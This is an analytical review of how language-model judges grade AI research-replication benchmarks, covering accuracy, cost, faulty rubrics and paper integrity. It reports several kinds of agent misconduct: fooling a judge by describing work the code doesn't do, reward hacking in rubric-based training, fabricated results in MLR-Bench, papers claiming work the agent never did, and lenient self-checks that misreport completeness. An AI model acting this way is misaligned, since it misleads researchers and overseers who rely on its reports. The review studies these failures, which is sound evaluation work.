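Five papers are enough to show that o3-mini is a far better judge than GPT-4o-mini, but too few to rank judges with similar scores. If a judge's F1 varied between papers with a standard deviation of 0.08, the average over five papers would have a standard error of about 0.04, which is larger than the 0.01 difference between o1 and o3-mini. Starace and colleagues say that o1's advantage on code and execution items may be noise.

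JudgeEval also doesn't measure how often two experts would disagree. When Starace and colleagues compare human graders with models, they assume the humans are always right. Some of the judge's apparent errors could be mistakes by the human graders, or grades on which reasonable experts would differ. If experts agreed with each other on only 90% of items, an accuracy of 0.83 would be closer to human level than it looks.

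The submissions in JudgeEval also differ from those the judge now has to grade, because researchers' code has different faults from an AI agent's. An original repository may lack an experiment, whereas an agent may write a function that has the right name and a convincing comment but does something slightly different from the paper's method. JudgeEval doesn't show how often o3-mini would detect this in a submission by a much stronger model.

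None of the submissions were designed to fool the judge. The judge reads the documentation when it grades every item, so an agent could try to earn credit by describing work that its code doesn't do. This would be especially concerning if developers trained agents on the judge's grades. Judges can miss severe problems even in short programs. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), one judge-based score fell by less than three points while most of the answers turned into invalid code, although the score gave credit for a question if the judge approved just one of 32 answers.

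Starace and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They write that SimpleJudge is less accurate than a human expert and not deterministic, that they can't rule out loopholes, and that future work should test judges with adversarial submissions. Their main reply is that judges will improve, which will make PaperBench scores more reliable. They released JudgeEval so others could measure this improvement. They also expect better judges to need less detailed rubrics, which would make new benchmarks of this kind easier to write.

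The expectation is reasonable, given that o3-mini did much better than GPT-4o for about half the cost. But a better judge makes only new scores more reliable, unless someone regrades the old submissions.

### What grading costs

The table shows the cost of grading one submission and of grading 20, one for each paper. The human figure is based on Starace and colleagues' assumption of 12 hours of work at $100 an hour. The GPT-5.4 figure comes from Chen and colleagues.

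| Grader | One submission | All 20 papers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human expert | $1,200 | $24,000 |
| o1 | $830 | $16,600 |
| o3-mini | $66 | $1,320 |
| GPT-5.4 | $42 | $832 |
| o3-mini, Code-Dev items only | $10 | $200 |

The estimated cost of human grading may well be too low, because it assumes 12 hours per submission and grading took "tens of hours" in the early experiments. At 30 hours per submission, grading all 20 papers would cost $60,000.

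Agents' results vary so much that repeated runs are hard to avoid, but they multiply these costs. On one paper about statistical inference, o3-mini with IterativeAgent scored 68.0%, 54.2% and 14.4% in three attempts. Grading three attempts at every paper costs about $4,000 with o3-mini as the judge and $72,000 with human experts.

As a compromise, experts could check a random sample of the judge's grades. At the same hourly rate, checking 5% of the items for 20 submissions would cost $1,200, plus the time the experts need to get to know each paper. This would measure the judge's error rates on the submissions being evaluated, which JudgeEval cannot do.

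Starace and colleagues also tried to make the judge cheaper by "pruning" the rubric. Below a certain depth, they merged all the requirements in a branch into one item, which the judge scored from 0 to 1. On one submission, keeping only the top three levels cut the cost to a tenth, and the total score stayed close to the one from the full rubric. They call this result preliminary and say that pruning worked badly in other cases. A similar total doesn't show that the judge graded each branch correctly, since errors in different branches can cancel out.

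### The judges that later users chose

Some later work kept the original judge, SimpleJudge with o3-mini. *DeepCode* (2025) used it on Code-Dev to score an agent that turns papers into code, and the agent averaged 73.5% over three attempts per paper. The comparison with o1's 43.3% is fair in that the same model judged both agents, although o3-mini may make different mistakes on each agent's code.

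The paper also concludes that DeepCode outperformed human experts, with 75.9% against 72.4% on three papers. The evidence for this is weak, because the difference is smaller than the stated uncertainty of 4.5 points, and because the humans also had to run experiments and match each paper's results, while DeepCode was graded only on its code. One difference favors the humans: their score is the best of three attempts, while DeepCode's is an average.

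Chen and colleagues switched to GPT-5.4 as the judge for the full benchmark. They reran BasicAgent and IterativeAgent with the same models as their own system, AiScientist, and graded everything with the new judge, so their main comparisons are sound in this respect. Their introduction also cites the 2025 scores of 21% for the best agent and 41% for human experts. These scores don't show that AiScientist, at 33.7%, has covered more than half of the distance between them, because they come from a different judge and the human score covers only three papers.

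Even a small difference between judges can change a comparison across years. GLM-5 with IterativeAgent scored 22.4% when judged by GPT-5.4, two points below the 24.4% that o1 scored when judged by o3-mini. If both judges have a recall of 0.83, but o3-mini wrongly passes 5% of failing items and GPT-5.4 only 2%, the formula above gives a true share of 24.9% for o1 and 25.2% for GLM-5, which would put GLM-5 slightly ahead.

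Rankings under a single judge are probably more stable. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), a test of agents that work from written skill instructions, replacing GPT-5.5 with Sonnet 5.5 as the judge lowered scores overall but did not change the order of the three models.

Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests on the UK government's GitHub account, includes a version of PaperBench. The documentation for that version recommends grading all agents with the same judge model and gives the exact version of o3-mini that Starace and colleagues used, so users can match the original set-up. The LLM judge works only with OpenAI models, so users would have to modify it to check whether, for instance, Claude Opus 4.6 is a more lenient judge.

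Some reports don't name their judge. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, the model scores one percentage point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on ten PaperBench papers, and in the card for GPT-5.2-Codex, that model scores above both. Neither card's description of the test names the model that graded the submissions, so readers can't compare these scores with anyone else's. A one-point difference on ten papers would be too small to interpret even if the judge were known.

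Running GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on JudgeEval would help connect the old scores with the new ones by showing how their errors differ from o3-mini's on the same five papers. Regrading o1's 2025 submissions with GPT-5.4 would be a more direct test. At about $42 per submission, grading one attempt at each of the 20 papers would cost about $840, roughly twice as much as a single 12-hour run of o1 did.

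## Later tests of language models as rubric graders

JudgeEval, the test of PaperBench's judge, covers only five papers and no judge model newer than o3-mini. Later studies tested newer judges on more items, though mostly on work other than full replications. Some measured agreement with human experts, others agreement between judges or the consistency of a single judge.

### Agreement with experts on single items

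*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuVerBench, a benchmark for measuring how well language model graders agree with people. It has 2,458 cases, each with an AI agent's output, one rubric item and a human label of pass or fail. The output is a research report in 1,615 cases and a log of a coding agent's work in the other 843. Two groups of people independently labeled every case and agreed on 90.4% of them (a kappa of 0.808). Peng and colleagues settled the disagreements by rechecking the evidence.

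They tested 18 judges and scored them by balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on items that should pass and its accuracy on items that should fail, so a judge that passes everything scores 50%.

| Grader | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Human annotators | 94.5% | 90.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
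| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |

The best judge does as well as the annotators on reports and about a point worse on coding logs. The human figures are probably a little too high, because the final labels were based partly on the annotators' own. The items were also easier to grade than those in many rubrics, because Peng and colleagues removed any that called for personal preference, combined several independent conditions or depended on missing information.

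Their error analysis is relevant to the PaperBench scores of 2026. On coding logs, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as requirements, while Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. This fits the suspicion that Claude Opus 4.6, which graded the high Code-Dev scores, is more lenient than GPT-5.4, which graded the full benchmark. But Opus 4.7 is a different version, and on research reports GPT-5.4 accepted near-matches while Opus 4.7 was strict.

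*Idea2Plan* (Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues, 2025) also measured agreement with experts, but on research plans. A model gets the idea behind a machine learning paper and writes a research plan. The judge then answers yes/no questions about the plan, such as whether it defines a particular metric. Two annotators graded 30 plans, each for a different paper, and agreed on 88.4% of the questions (a kappa of 0.768). A third annotator settled the disagreements.

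| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per plan |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.771 | 0.878 | 0.821 | $0.01 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.744 | 0.911 | 0.819 | $0.07 |
| o4-mini | 0.858 | 0.918 | 0.887 | $0.10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.736 | 0.970 | 0.837 | $0.07 |
| GPT-5 | 0.918 | 0.956 | 0.937 | $0.17 |

All five judges wrongly passed more items than they wrongly failed. GPT-5-mini passed 97% of the items that the experts passed, but about a quarter of its passes were wrong. Huang and colleagues chose o4-mini for their benchmark, although GPT-5 was more accurate and cost only seven cents more per plan.

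Grading a plan is much easier than grading a replication. A plan is short enough to fit into one prompt, and for most questions the grader checks whether the plan mentions something. The grader doesn't have to work out whether a program does what its comments describe.

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges with human graders on software engineering, using 200 gradings of work by Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Agreement with the human graders, measured by kappa, was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Opus 4.5. The sample is small enough that the gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 could be due to chance. As in RuVerBench, experts had removed invalid or ambiguous items beforehand.

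Even a judge this accurate can distort all-or-nothing scores, which *SWE Atlas* uses. Its questions about code have about ten required items each. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of correct items, independently of one another, a flawless answer to a ten-item question passes only 74% of the time. With partial credit, the same answer would score 97% on average.

### Consistency, voting and agreement between judges

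Raghavendra and colleagues also had Opus 4.5 grade the same 30 answers five times, and it gave the same grade every time on 99.2% of the items. In a separate test of agreement between judges on 1,306 items, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had a kappa of 0.84, while Opus 4.6 had a kappa of about 0.74 with each of them. If about half of the items pass, two judges with a kappa of 0.74 give different grades on 13% of them. Opus 4.5's near-perfect consistency is therefore weak evidence that another good judge would give the same grades.

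Repeating a grading has limited value because the results differ so little. Peng and colleagues had each of six judge models grade a fifth of RuVerBench several times, then took the majority vote of each model's gradings. Accuracy rose a little, more on coding logs than on reports, and most of the gain came within three to five votes.

A panel of different models might also correct mistakes that one judge makes every time. Peng and colleagues compared the wrong grades of GPT-5.4, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and found an average overlap of 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding logs. If two judges each made mistakes on a random 13% of items, both would be wrong on about 7% of the items that either got wrong. So some items are hard for every judge, but most mistakes are made by only one model.

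The wording of the judge's instructions also matters. Peng and colleagues compared their default prompt with a strict one, which required explicit and complete fulfillment, and a flexible one, which accepted equivalent wording. On coding logs, the strict prompt raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. Kimi was the strongest of the six models, which counts against their conclusion that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. The test included only about 170 coding items, so changes of a few points could be noise. It is safer to conclude that a prompt tuned for one judge may lower another's score.

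Batching, or grading several rubric items in one call, saves money because the judge reads the submission only once. It made little difference to accuracy on research reports, but on coding logs every judge did worse once a call contained four or five items, often by more than ten points. PaperBench's SimpleJudge avoids this problem by grading one item per call.

### Stress tests with altered submissions

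Agreement on ordinary submissions doesn't show how a judge responds when the same content looks different. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that tests this. The tool rewrites responses in ways that shouldn't change the grade, such as adding blank lines, paraphrasing or using more words. It also makes changes that should reverse the grade, then counts how often the judge gives the expected grade.

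None of the four judges tested was reliable on every benchmark. On yes/no questions about harmful content, average accuracy ranged from 60% to 79%, depending on the judge and the benchmark. On student essays with scores from 1 to 6, it ranged from 37% to 53%.

Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes disturb judges more than paraphrases do. The essay results don't support this well, because the judges gave the expected score to only 37.5% of unaltered copies and to 35% to 52.5% of reformatted ones. They probably missed the expected score so often largely because the scale had six points, which makes it easy to be off by one. In another test, on essays written to deserve a particular score, the judges were off by less than half a point on average.

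The tests on agent logs are closer to research grading. An AI editor changed 16 logs so that they broke a rule in the rubric, and people checked the edits. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each graded 14 of these logs correctly, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded 11 correctly. On 16 logs edited to satisfy the rubric, Opus 4.5 was right on 15 and Gemini on 12. A panel of three judges was no more accurate over all 32 logs than the best single judge. The samples are too small to rank these models, and newer judges may do better. But the results show that a judge can miss a violation edited into an otherwise normal log, which is a kind of mistake JudgeEval doesn't test for.

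### Replica: ranking whole replications

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to PaperBench. Its benchmark, Replica, has 310 tasks from 100 papers on machine learning and its use in science. The agent gets a paper with one results figure removed and has one hour to reproduce that figure, using a seventh of a GPU. Most experiments are too large for these limits, so the agent has to design a smaller version that still tests the paper's claim.

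Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without access to the missing figure. The rubric covers five dimensions: match with the figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness of the experiment, use of the computing budget and scientific integrity. The judge, GPT-5.5 running as a coding agent, gets the original figure, the code and the full log. It has ten minutes to investigate and can rerun the code in that time, whereas PaperBench's judge only reads files. GPT-5.5 scores each dimension from 0 to 1 and averages the scores.

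Falck and colleagues compared this rubric judge with a general judge. The general judge used the same model but one prompt for all tasks, similar to the instructions for human graders. They picked ten tasks on which the two judges disagreed most. Nineteen people who had or were pursuing PhDs then produced 76 rankings of six attempts each, without knowing which agent made each attempt.

The measure of agreement is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The last column converts tau to the share of pairs in the same order, assuming no ties.

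| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Same order |
|---|---:|---:|
| Rubric judge, two runs | 0.66 | 83% |
| General judge, two runs | 0.46 | 73% |
| Two human experts | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge and expert | 0.19 | 60% |
| General judge and expert | 0.15 | 58% |

The task-specific rubric clearly improves consistency, which the first two rows measure, but adds little to agreement with experts, which the last two measure. Six attempts make 15 pairs, and the rubric judge agrees with an expert on about 0.3 more pairs than the general judge does. On pairs that the two judges ordered differently, the experts agreed with the rubric judge 63% of the time, which was not significantly more than half (*p* = 0.109).

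Falck and colleagues' claim that the rubric judge reliably captures human taste is stronger than these results justify. Their choice of disputed tasks makes both judges look worse than they would on typical ones. The experts also disagreed a lot with each other, so no judge could have matched all of them. But the rubric judge's repeated judgments match each other far more than they match any expert's, so their consistency can't come only from reflecting the same qualities the experts respond to.

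The judge agreed with experts much more often when its scores were far apart. In a second study, 11 experts made 41 rankings, each of three attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Faraday, the agent that Falck and colleagues trained. The study used only cases in which the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 above both rivals. The experts put Faraday first in 29 of the 41 rankings (71%), compared with the third expected by chance. Experts therefore usually notice a gap of 0.2 or more on this judge's scale. Because the cases were selected this way, the study can't show how often experts would prefer Faraday on a random task.

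### Comparing AI drafts with human ones

Some benchmarks use a language model judge to compare agents with people. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that such comparisons can be badly wrong. In the study, 105 researchers compared pairs of literature reviews on topics they knew, without being told which drafts came from AI systems. Across about 3,000 judgments, human drafts ranked first overall. AI drafts won 23.0% of the comparisons with human drafts that had a winner (208 of 904).

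An open model, Qwen3-235B, then judged 500 of the pairs. It ranked GPT-5.2's drafts first out of ten on overall usefulness and human drafts eighth. Elo ratings based on the experts' judgments put human drafts 220 points ahead of GPT-5.2's, while those based on Qwen's put them 2,180 points behind. A second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, agreed with Qwen on 74.7% of the overall judgments, so adding another judge would not have exposed the problem. Zhao and colleagues suspect that both models reward the fluent, polished text typical of language models.

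The judge had to pick the better draft without a detailed rubric, which leaves more room for taste than grading a leaf item does. Adding examples of expert judgments to the prompt raised the correlation between the judge's ranking of the systems and the experts' ranking from 0.467 to 0.792.

The result still casts doubt on comparisons with PaperBench's human baseline. If o3-mini gives AI-written code more credit than equally good human code, the true gap between people and o1 is larger than their scores of 41.4% and 26.6% suggest. As current agents approach or pass the baseline, the same bias would make them appear to outperform people before they do. Experts could settle the question by grading a sample of human and AI submissions.

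### When the score becomes a training reward

Developers also use rubric scores to train agents, which rewards the agent for exploiting any weakness in the judge. Falck and colleagues trained Faraday this way, starting from Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model that can call on a larger coding agent. In each round, Faraday attempted a task eight times, and training made the choices in the higher-scoring attempts more likely.

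Small differences between the eight attempts therefore matter, and random variation in grading can hide them. Averaging three gradings by the rubric judge left about as much noise as averaging eight by the general judge. This is a good reason to use a task-specific rubric in training, even if it adds little agreement with experts. The judge also estimated how much each step had contributed to the result. When Falck and colleagues removed these estimates late in training, the agent's scores collapsed after about 50 rounds.

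After training, Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the new ones. But the same judge produced both these scores and the training reward, so part of the gain could come from learning what this judge scores highly. On the new tasks, Faraday's average lead was 6% over Claude and 8% over GPT-5.5. Nobody has checked leads of that size against human opinion.

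The attempts that Falck and colleagues read by hand suggest that at least some of the improvement is real. In replicating a paper on agents that improve their own code, for example, Faraday ran the search for better agents, while a rival hand-coded the agent that the search was supposed to discover. Falck and colleagues picked the cases with the largest leads, so these may not be typical. Researchers from four of the original papers also commented on one Faraday replication each. They praised parts of the work, but one thought the chosen problem was "probably too easy", and there was also a complaint about "unnecessarily convoluted code".

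Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found clear evidence, in a simpler setting than machine learning research, that models can learn to satisfy a rubric without doing better work. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions. One version got its rewards from a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another from a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 regraded the answers at regular intervals.

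With the weak judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the items that the training judge had just begun to mark as passed. With the weak judge, the share of these items that all three panel members rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on the medical questions and from 63% to 75% on the science questions. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow.

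Training with the stronger judge didn't solve the whole problem. Judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without a rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including content, so the model could raise its score by adding more. The judges without a rubric were also language models, so this is weaker evidence than a human study would be.

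Falck and colleagues hid the rubric from Faraday to discourage this behavior. Mahmoud and colleagues' model also didn't see its rubrics during training, but it still learned to exploit the judge because it could learn from rewards alone what the judge accepts. Faraday's judge is much stronger than GPT-4o-mini and can rerun code, which should make it harder to exploit. Testing whether that is enough would require comparing the judge's grades with human grades on randomly chosen tasks.

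Two papers propose remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random part of the rubric at each training step, so the model can't adapt to one fixed set of items. It also tracks how many rubric items the training judge passes but a stronger judge rejects. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts, on the grounds that other methods leave the faults in place.

### When the answer key is wrong

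Even a perfect judge gives wrong grades if the rubric or the reference answers contain mistakes. CORE-Bench is a clear example. Agents get a published paper's code and data, run the code and answer questions about the results. A program, not an LLM judge, checks the answers.

In December 2025, the benchmark's makers reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that grading errors had affected eight tasks. They had run each paper's code three times and accepted answers within a range predicted from those runs. When all three runs gave the same number, the range had no width, so a tiny rounding difference counted as a failure. Other questions were vague enough to have several valid answers, but the program accepted only one. The makers also removed a ninth task because the data it needed was no longer online.

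These corrections raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%, and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page now lists the benchmark as solved. The mistakes had gone unnoticed because the best agents scored about 20% when the benchmark came out, and few got far enough to give a correct answer that didn't match the key.

PaperBench's rubrics may have similar faults that only strong agents will expose. An author approved each rubric as a description of how the paper did the work, but a capable agent may find another correct way. JudgeEval wouldn't detect this because its human graders and the judge use the same rubric. Peng and colleagues found that about 6% of the items in RuVerBench's sources were ambiguous or impossible to verify, although the sources' makers had also checked them.

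### What makes an item easy or hard to grade

Judges do best when the evidence is explicit and in one place. On RuVerBench's research reports, every judge except Llama-3.1-8B scored at least 91.7% on items about format. Items about reasoning were harder, and GPT-5.4 scored 95.1% on format but 86.4% on logic. PaperBench's judge was similarly better at comparing results with the paper than at checking code.

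Long logs are harder to grade because the evidence is spread out. The coding logs averaged 49,400 tokens, compared with 7,100 for the reports. An item about how an agent used its tools may require checking every tool call, because one violation anywhere fails the item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8% on items about planning and 72.1% on items about tools.

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 sort 53,447 wrongly passed items by type of mistake. The most common mistake, at 32.9%, was passing an item that asked for two things when the answer contained only one. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. PaperBench has items with more than one requirement, such as the one about rescaling rewards and sorting them into bins. Splitting that item in two would make each half easier to check but would require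 another call to the judge.

Judges also give credit for behavior that is related to a rubric item but doesn't satisfy it. In an example based on a RuVerBench case, a user asks a coding agent to paste a secret key, and the agent refuses by citing a confidential rule from its instructions. The rubric item requires the agent to keep those instructions confidential. The judge marks the item as satisfied because the agent protected the key, even though it disclosed the rule.

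Some items are hard for people to judge too. Zhao and colleagues' experts agreed with each other 83.3% of the time on which review covered the literature better, but only 55.6% of the time on which made better suggestions for future research. More precise wording can help when an item is vague, such as a request for the "most up-to-date" figures with no date given. It helps less when experts understand the question but disagree about the answer, as they often did about which replication in Replica was best.

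## Into the Unknown: high partial scores and no valid paper

PaperBench and Replica use completed research, so a judge can compare the agent's results with published ones. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses open problems, which have no published results to compare with, so scientists specified beforehand what a successful paper would have to contain. Nine agents then wrote 15 papers each. The best agent met more than 80% of the requirements specific to each project, but none of the 135 papers met all of them.

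### Fifteen directions that nobody had published

The benchmark starts from 15 existing papers, mostly in quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and scientific machine learning. For each, one of its authors proposed a follow-up that would deserve publication if done well and that, as far as they knew, nobody had published. Ten scientists took part, most of them current or former staff of US Department of Energy laboratories.

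Some of the directions call for a better method, such as a learned replacement for a hand-designed description of an atom's surroundings. About half are exploratory. In one, the agent must find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate. RE-Bench's kind of scoring wouldn't work there because the agent has no single number to improve.

The agent gets the original paper with its code and data, and has to submit a new paper, new code and the logs of its experiments. It may use the internet and has no time limit. It has a machine with eight H200 GPUs for six of the papers. When the agent stops, the benchmark's software can restart it up to five times to check and improve its work. Unlike in PaperBench, the agent also gets a task specification that states every condition the judge will grade it on.

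Claude Opus 5 drafted the specifications and rubrics from the scientists' answers, and the scientists then made 112 edits. Each project has two rubrics. The *integrity* rubric covers whether the paper is a true account of the work, for example whether its numbers trace back to the logs. The *direction-specific* rubric covers completeness (the required files and records) and the scientist's bar (the conditions for a successful follow-up). The judge, GPT-6-Astra running as a coding agent, grades every submission four times, and an item must pass at least three of the four gradings.

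### Three ways to count the same items

PaperBench would combine these items into one weighted score. Lee and colleagues instead report three results for each agent. Item-level grading gives the share of items passed. Strict grading gives the share of papers that pass every item in a check, and 90% grading gives the share that pass at least 90% of them. A paper is *valid* only if it passes all three checks under strict grading.

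The last six columns of the table count papers out of 15.

| Agent | Integrity items | Direction items | Integrity, 90% | Integrity, strict | Complete, 90% | Complete, strict | Scientist's bar, 90% | Scientist's bar, strict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-6-Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 13 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 9 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
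| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only 21 of the 135 papers passed the strict integrity check. One paper, by GPT-6-Astra, was complete and free of integrity failures, but it didn't meet the scientist's bar.

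Strict grading doesn't separate the six weakest agents, but item-level grading does. The two methods also rank agents differently. Claude Opus 5.5 passed slightly more integrity items than GPT-5.6 Sol but had fewer clean papers, four against six, because Sol's failures were more concentrated in a few papers. With 15 papers each, a difference of two could be luck.

Of the 135 submissions, 128 failed the completeness check because required files or records were inadequate. These included a plan written before the experiments and a training log for each run. A scientist might still find such a paper useful, although missing logs make its numbers harder to check. The failures in the research itself are more serious. The judge found that 120 submissions did not meet requirements on method or protocol, 104 had inadequate analysis and 83 missed scientific targets.

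### What the integrity failures were

Lee and colleagues sorted the integrity failures into seven categories. One paper can be in several.

| Failure | Papers |
|---|---:|
| The paper and its code don't match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent didn't do | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |
| Comparisons or conclusions are misleading | 21 |
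| The paper misreports the baseline's results | 15 |
| The agent typed in results and presented them as computed | 2 |

*Into the Unknown* describes the 114 papers as not honest, but the failures vary a lot in severity. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes all the published judgments and gives examples. One paper claims 400 passes through the training data when the logs show 320. Another claims ten repetitions when the agent ran nine. A third describes a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applies. The first two are errors of detail, while the third could undermine the paper's main result.

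Earlier agents more often invented results outright. In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had Claude Code, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out experiments for ten machine learning projects. In eight, the reported results came from synthetic or placeholder data. When an experiment crashed, the agent often generated plausible numbers, and did so even when its instructions forbade fabrication. Expert reviewers, who mainly read the papers, caught some of this because the numbers looked wrong. One noticed that random sampling had scored 0.65 when it should have scored close to 0.5. The LLM judge caught more cases because it could inspect the code and logs.

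*MLR-Bench* also shows how an average can hide a low soundness score. Papers that Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced from start to finish scored 7.75 out of 10 for clarity, 7.10 for novelty, 5.50 for significance and 4.05 for soundness. These four scores average 6.1, but the judge's separate overall rating was 4.7, presumably because clear writing and a new idea don't make up for unsound experiments.

The agents in *Into the Unknown* rarely typed in made-up results, and most of their unsupported numbers were real but misattributed. Alfaqeeh and colleagues checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. Excluding those that weren't results, they found 53 without proper support. Of these, 47 appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, the baseline model, a single run that the paper presented as an average, or a similar mismatch. The other six weren't in the files. When the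 sample is weighted to represent all the numbers in these papers, about four in five unsupported numbers were misattributed.

Misattributing a number may be a less alarming sign of an agent's intentions than inventing one, but it can mislead a reader just as badly. It is also harder to detect automatically. A program that checked only whether a number appeared somewhere in the agent's files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

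### What partial credit is worth when the work wasn't done

Suppose two drafts each pass 17 of 18 integrity items. Draft E claims ten repetitions, but the agent ran nine. Draft F reports that the new method still works without one of its components, but the agent never ran that experiment. Both score 94%, so they pass the 90% grading and fail the strict one.

Draft E needs only a corrected sentence or one more run, while Draft F needs a new experiment that could overturn its conclusion. None of the three gradings distinguishes between the drafts, because they all count failed items regardless of what failed. Weighting serious failures more heavily would help, but a researcher who reads Draft F without the judge's report still wouldn't know that anything was missing.

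An integrity score therefore differs from a progress score. An agent that finishes 65% of a project leaves work that someone can continue, but when a paper passes 65% of its integrity items, the reader doesn't know which claims to believe and may have to check them all. In the second of two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labeled, about 31% of the numbers lacked support, after weighting. The sample was small (60 numbers from eight papers), but the papers they scanned contained about 147 precise numbers each, so a typical one may have dozens of unsupported numbers.

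Some of the checking can be automated. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the result files. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 traced to the right result. But it certified only about a quarter of all numbers, and most of the rest were also fine. At two minutes each, checking the other 110 or so numbers in each paper by hand would take nearly four hours, not including time to judge the quality of the experiments.

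The program's results also cast doubt on one of the high integrity scores. It certified 76% of GPT-6-Astra's numbers and 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's, although Opus 5.5 passed 90.4% of its integrity items. Each paper's rubric has only two or three items on whether numbers are traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the judge checked a few headline figures, which Opus 5.5 got right, and missed problems in the rest. They haven't confirmed this with a larger labeled sample.

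Thorough checking requires both reading the code and running it. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond the Text* that reading shows whether the described method exists but not whether it produced the reported numbers, while rerunning can reproduce the numbers without showing that the code implements the method. Missing materials often prevent a thorough check. Shen, Wu and colleagues had to exclude 79 of the 188 agent-written projects they considered for a test set because a dataset or trained model was unavailable.

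Agents' own reports are a poor substitute. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found that in 58 the agent had been too lenient in checking its own work. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods under two settings, but its launch script included only one of them. The agent then based its completeness check on the script's list instead of the plan. The check showed 41 of 41 runs complete, and the agent relied on this result in later reviews.

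### How far the scientists agreed with the judge

To test the grading, Lee and colleagues sent the original papers' authors three follow-ups each, written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The authors didn't know which agent had written which paper. They said whether each follow-up had met its goal, what its major weaknesses were, and how its quality and impact compared with their own paper's.

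Lee and colleagues split the answers into separate judgments, then measured how many of these the rubrics covered and how often the judge agreed on the covered ones. The percentages are averages over papers, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Question | Expert judgments | Covered by the rubrics | Judge agreed, if covered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Did it meet the direction? | 41 | 100% (91–100) | 100% (91–100) |
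| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 97% (91–100) | 80% (68–91) |
| Does it match the original in quality and impact? | 73 | 89% (73–100) | 69% (54–83) |

The full agreement on the first question is encouraging because the scientists set the conditions before seeing any of the papers. But none of the papers met the scientist's bar under strict grading, and if nearly all of the 41 judgments were negative, the test was fairly easy, because a judge that rejected everything would also have agreed with every negative verdict.

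The other two rows have a similar weakness. They measure how many of the experts' criticisms the judge shared, but not how many of the judge's criticisms the experts would have accepted, so a judge that is far too strict would do well. The experts also weren't asked to check the papers against the code and logs, so the study provides little evidence about whether the 114 integrity failures are correct.

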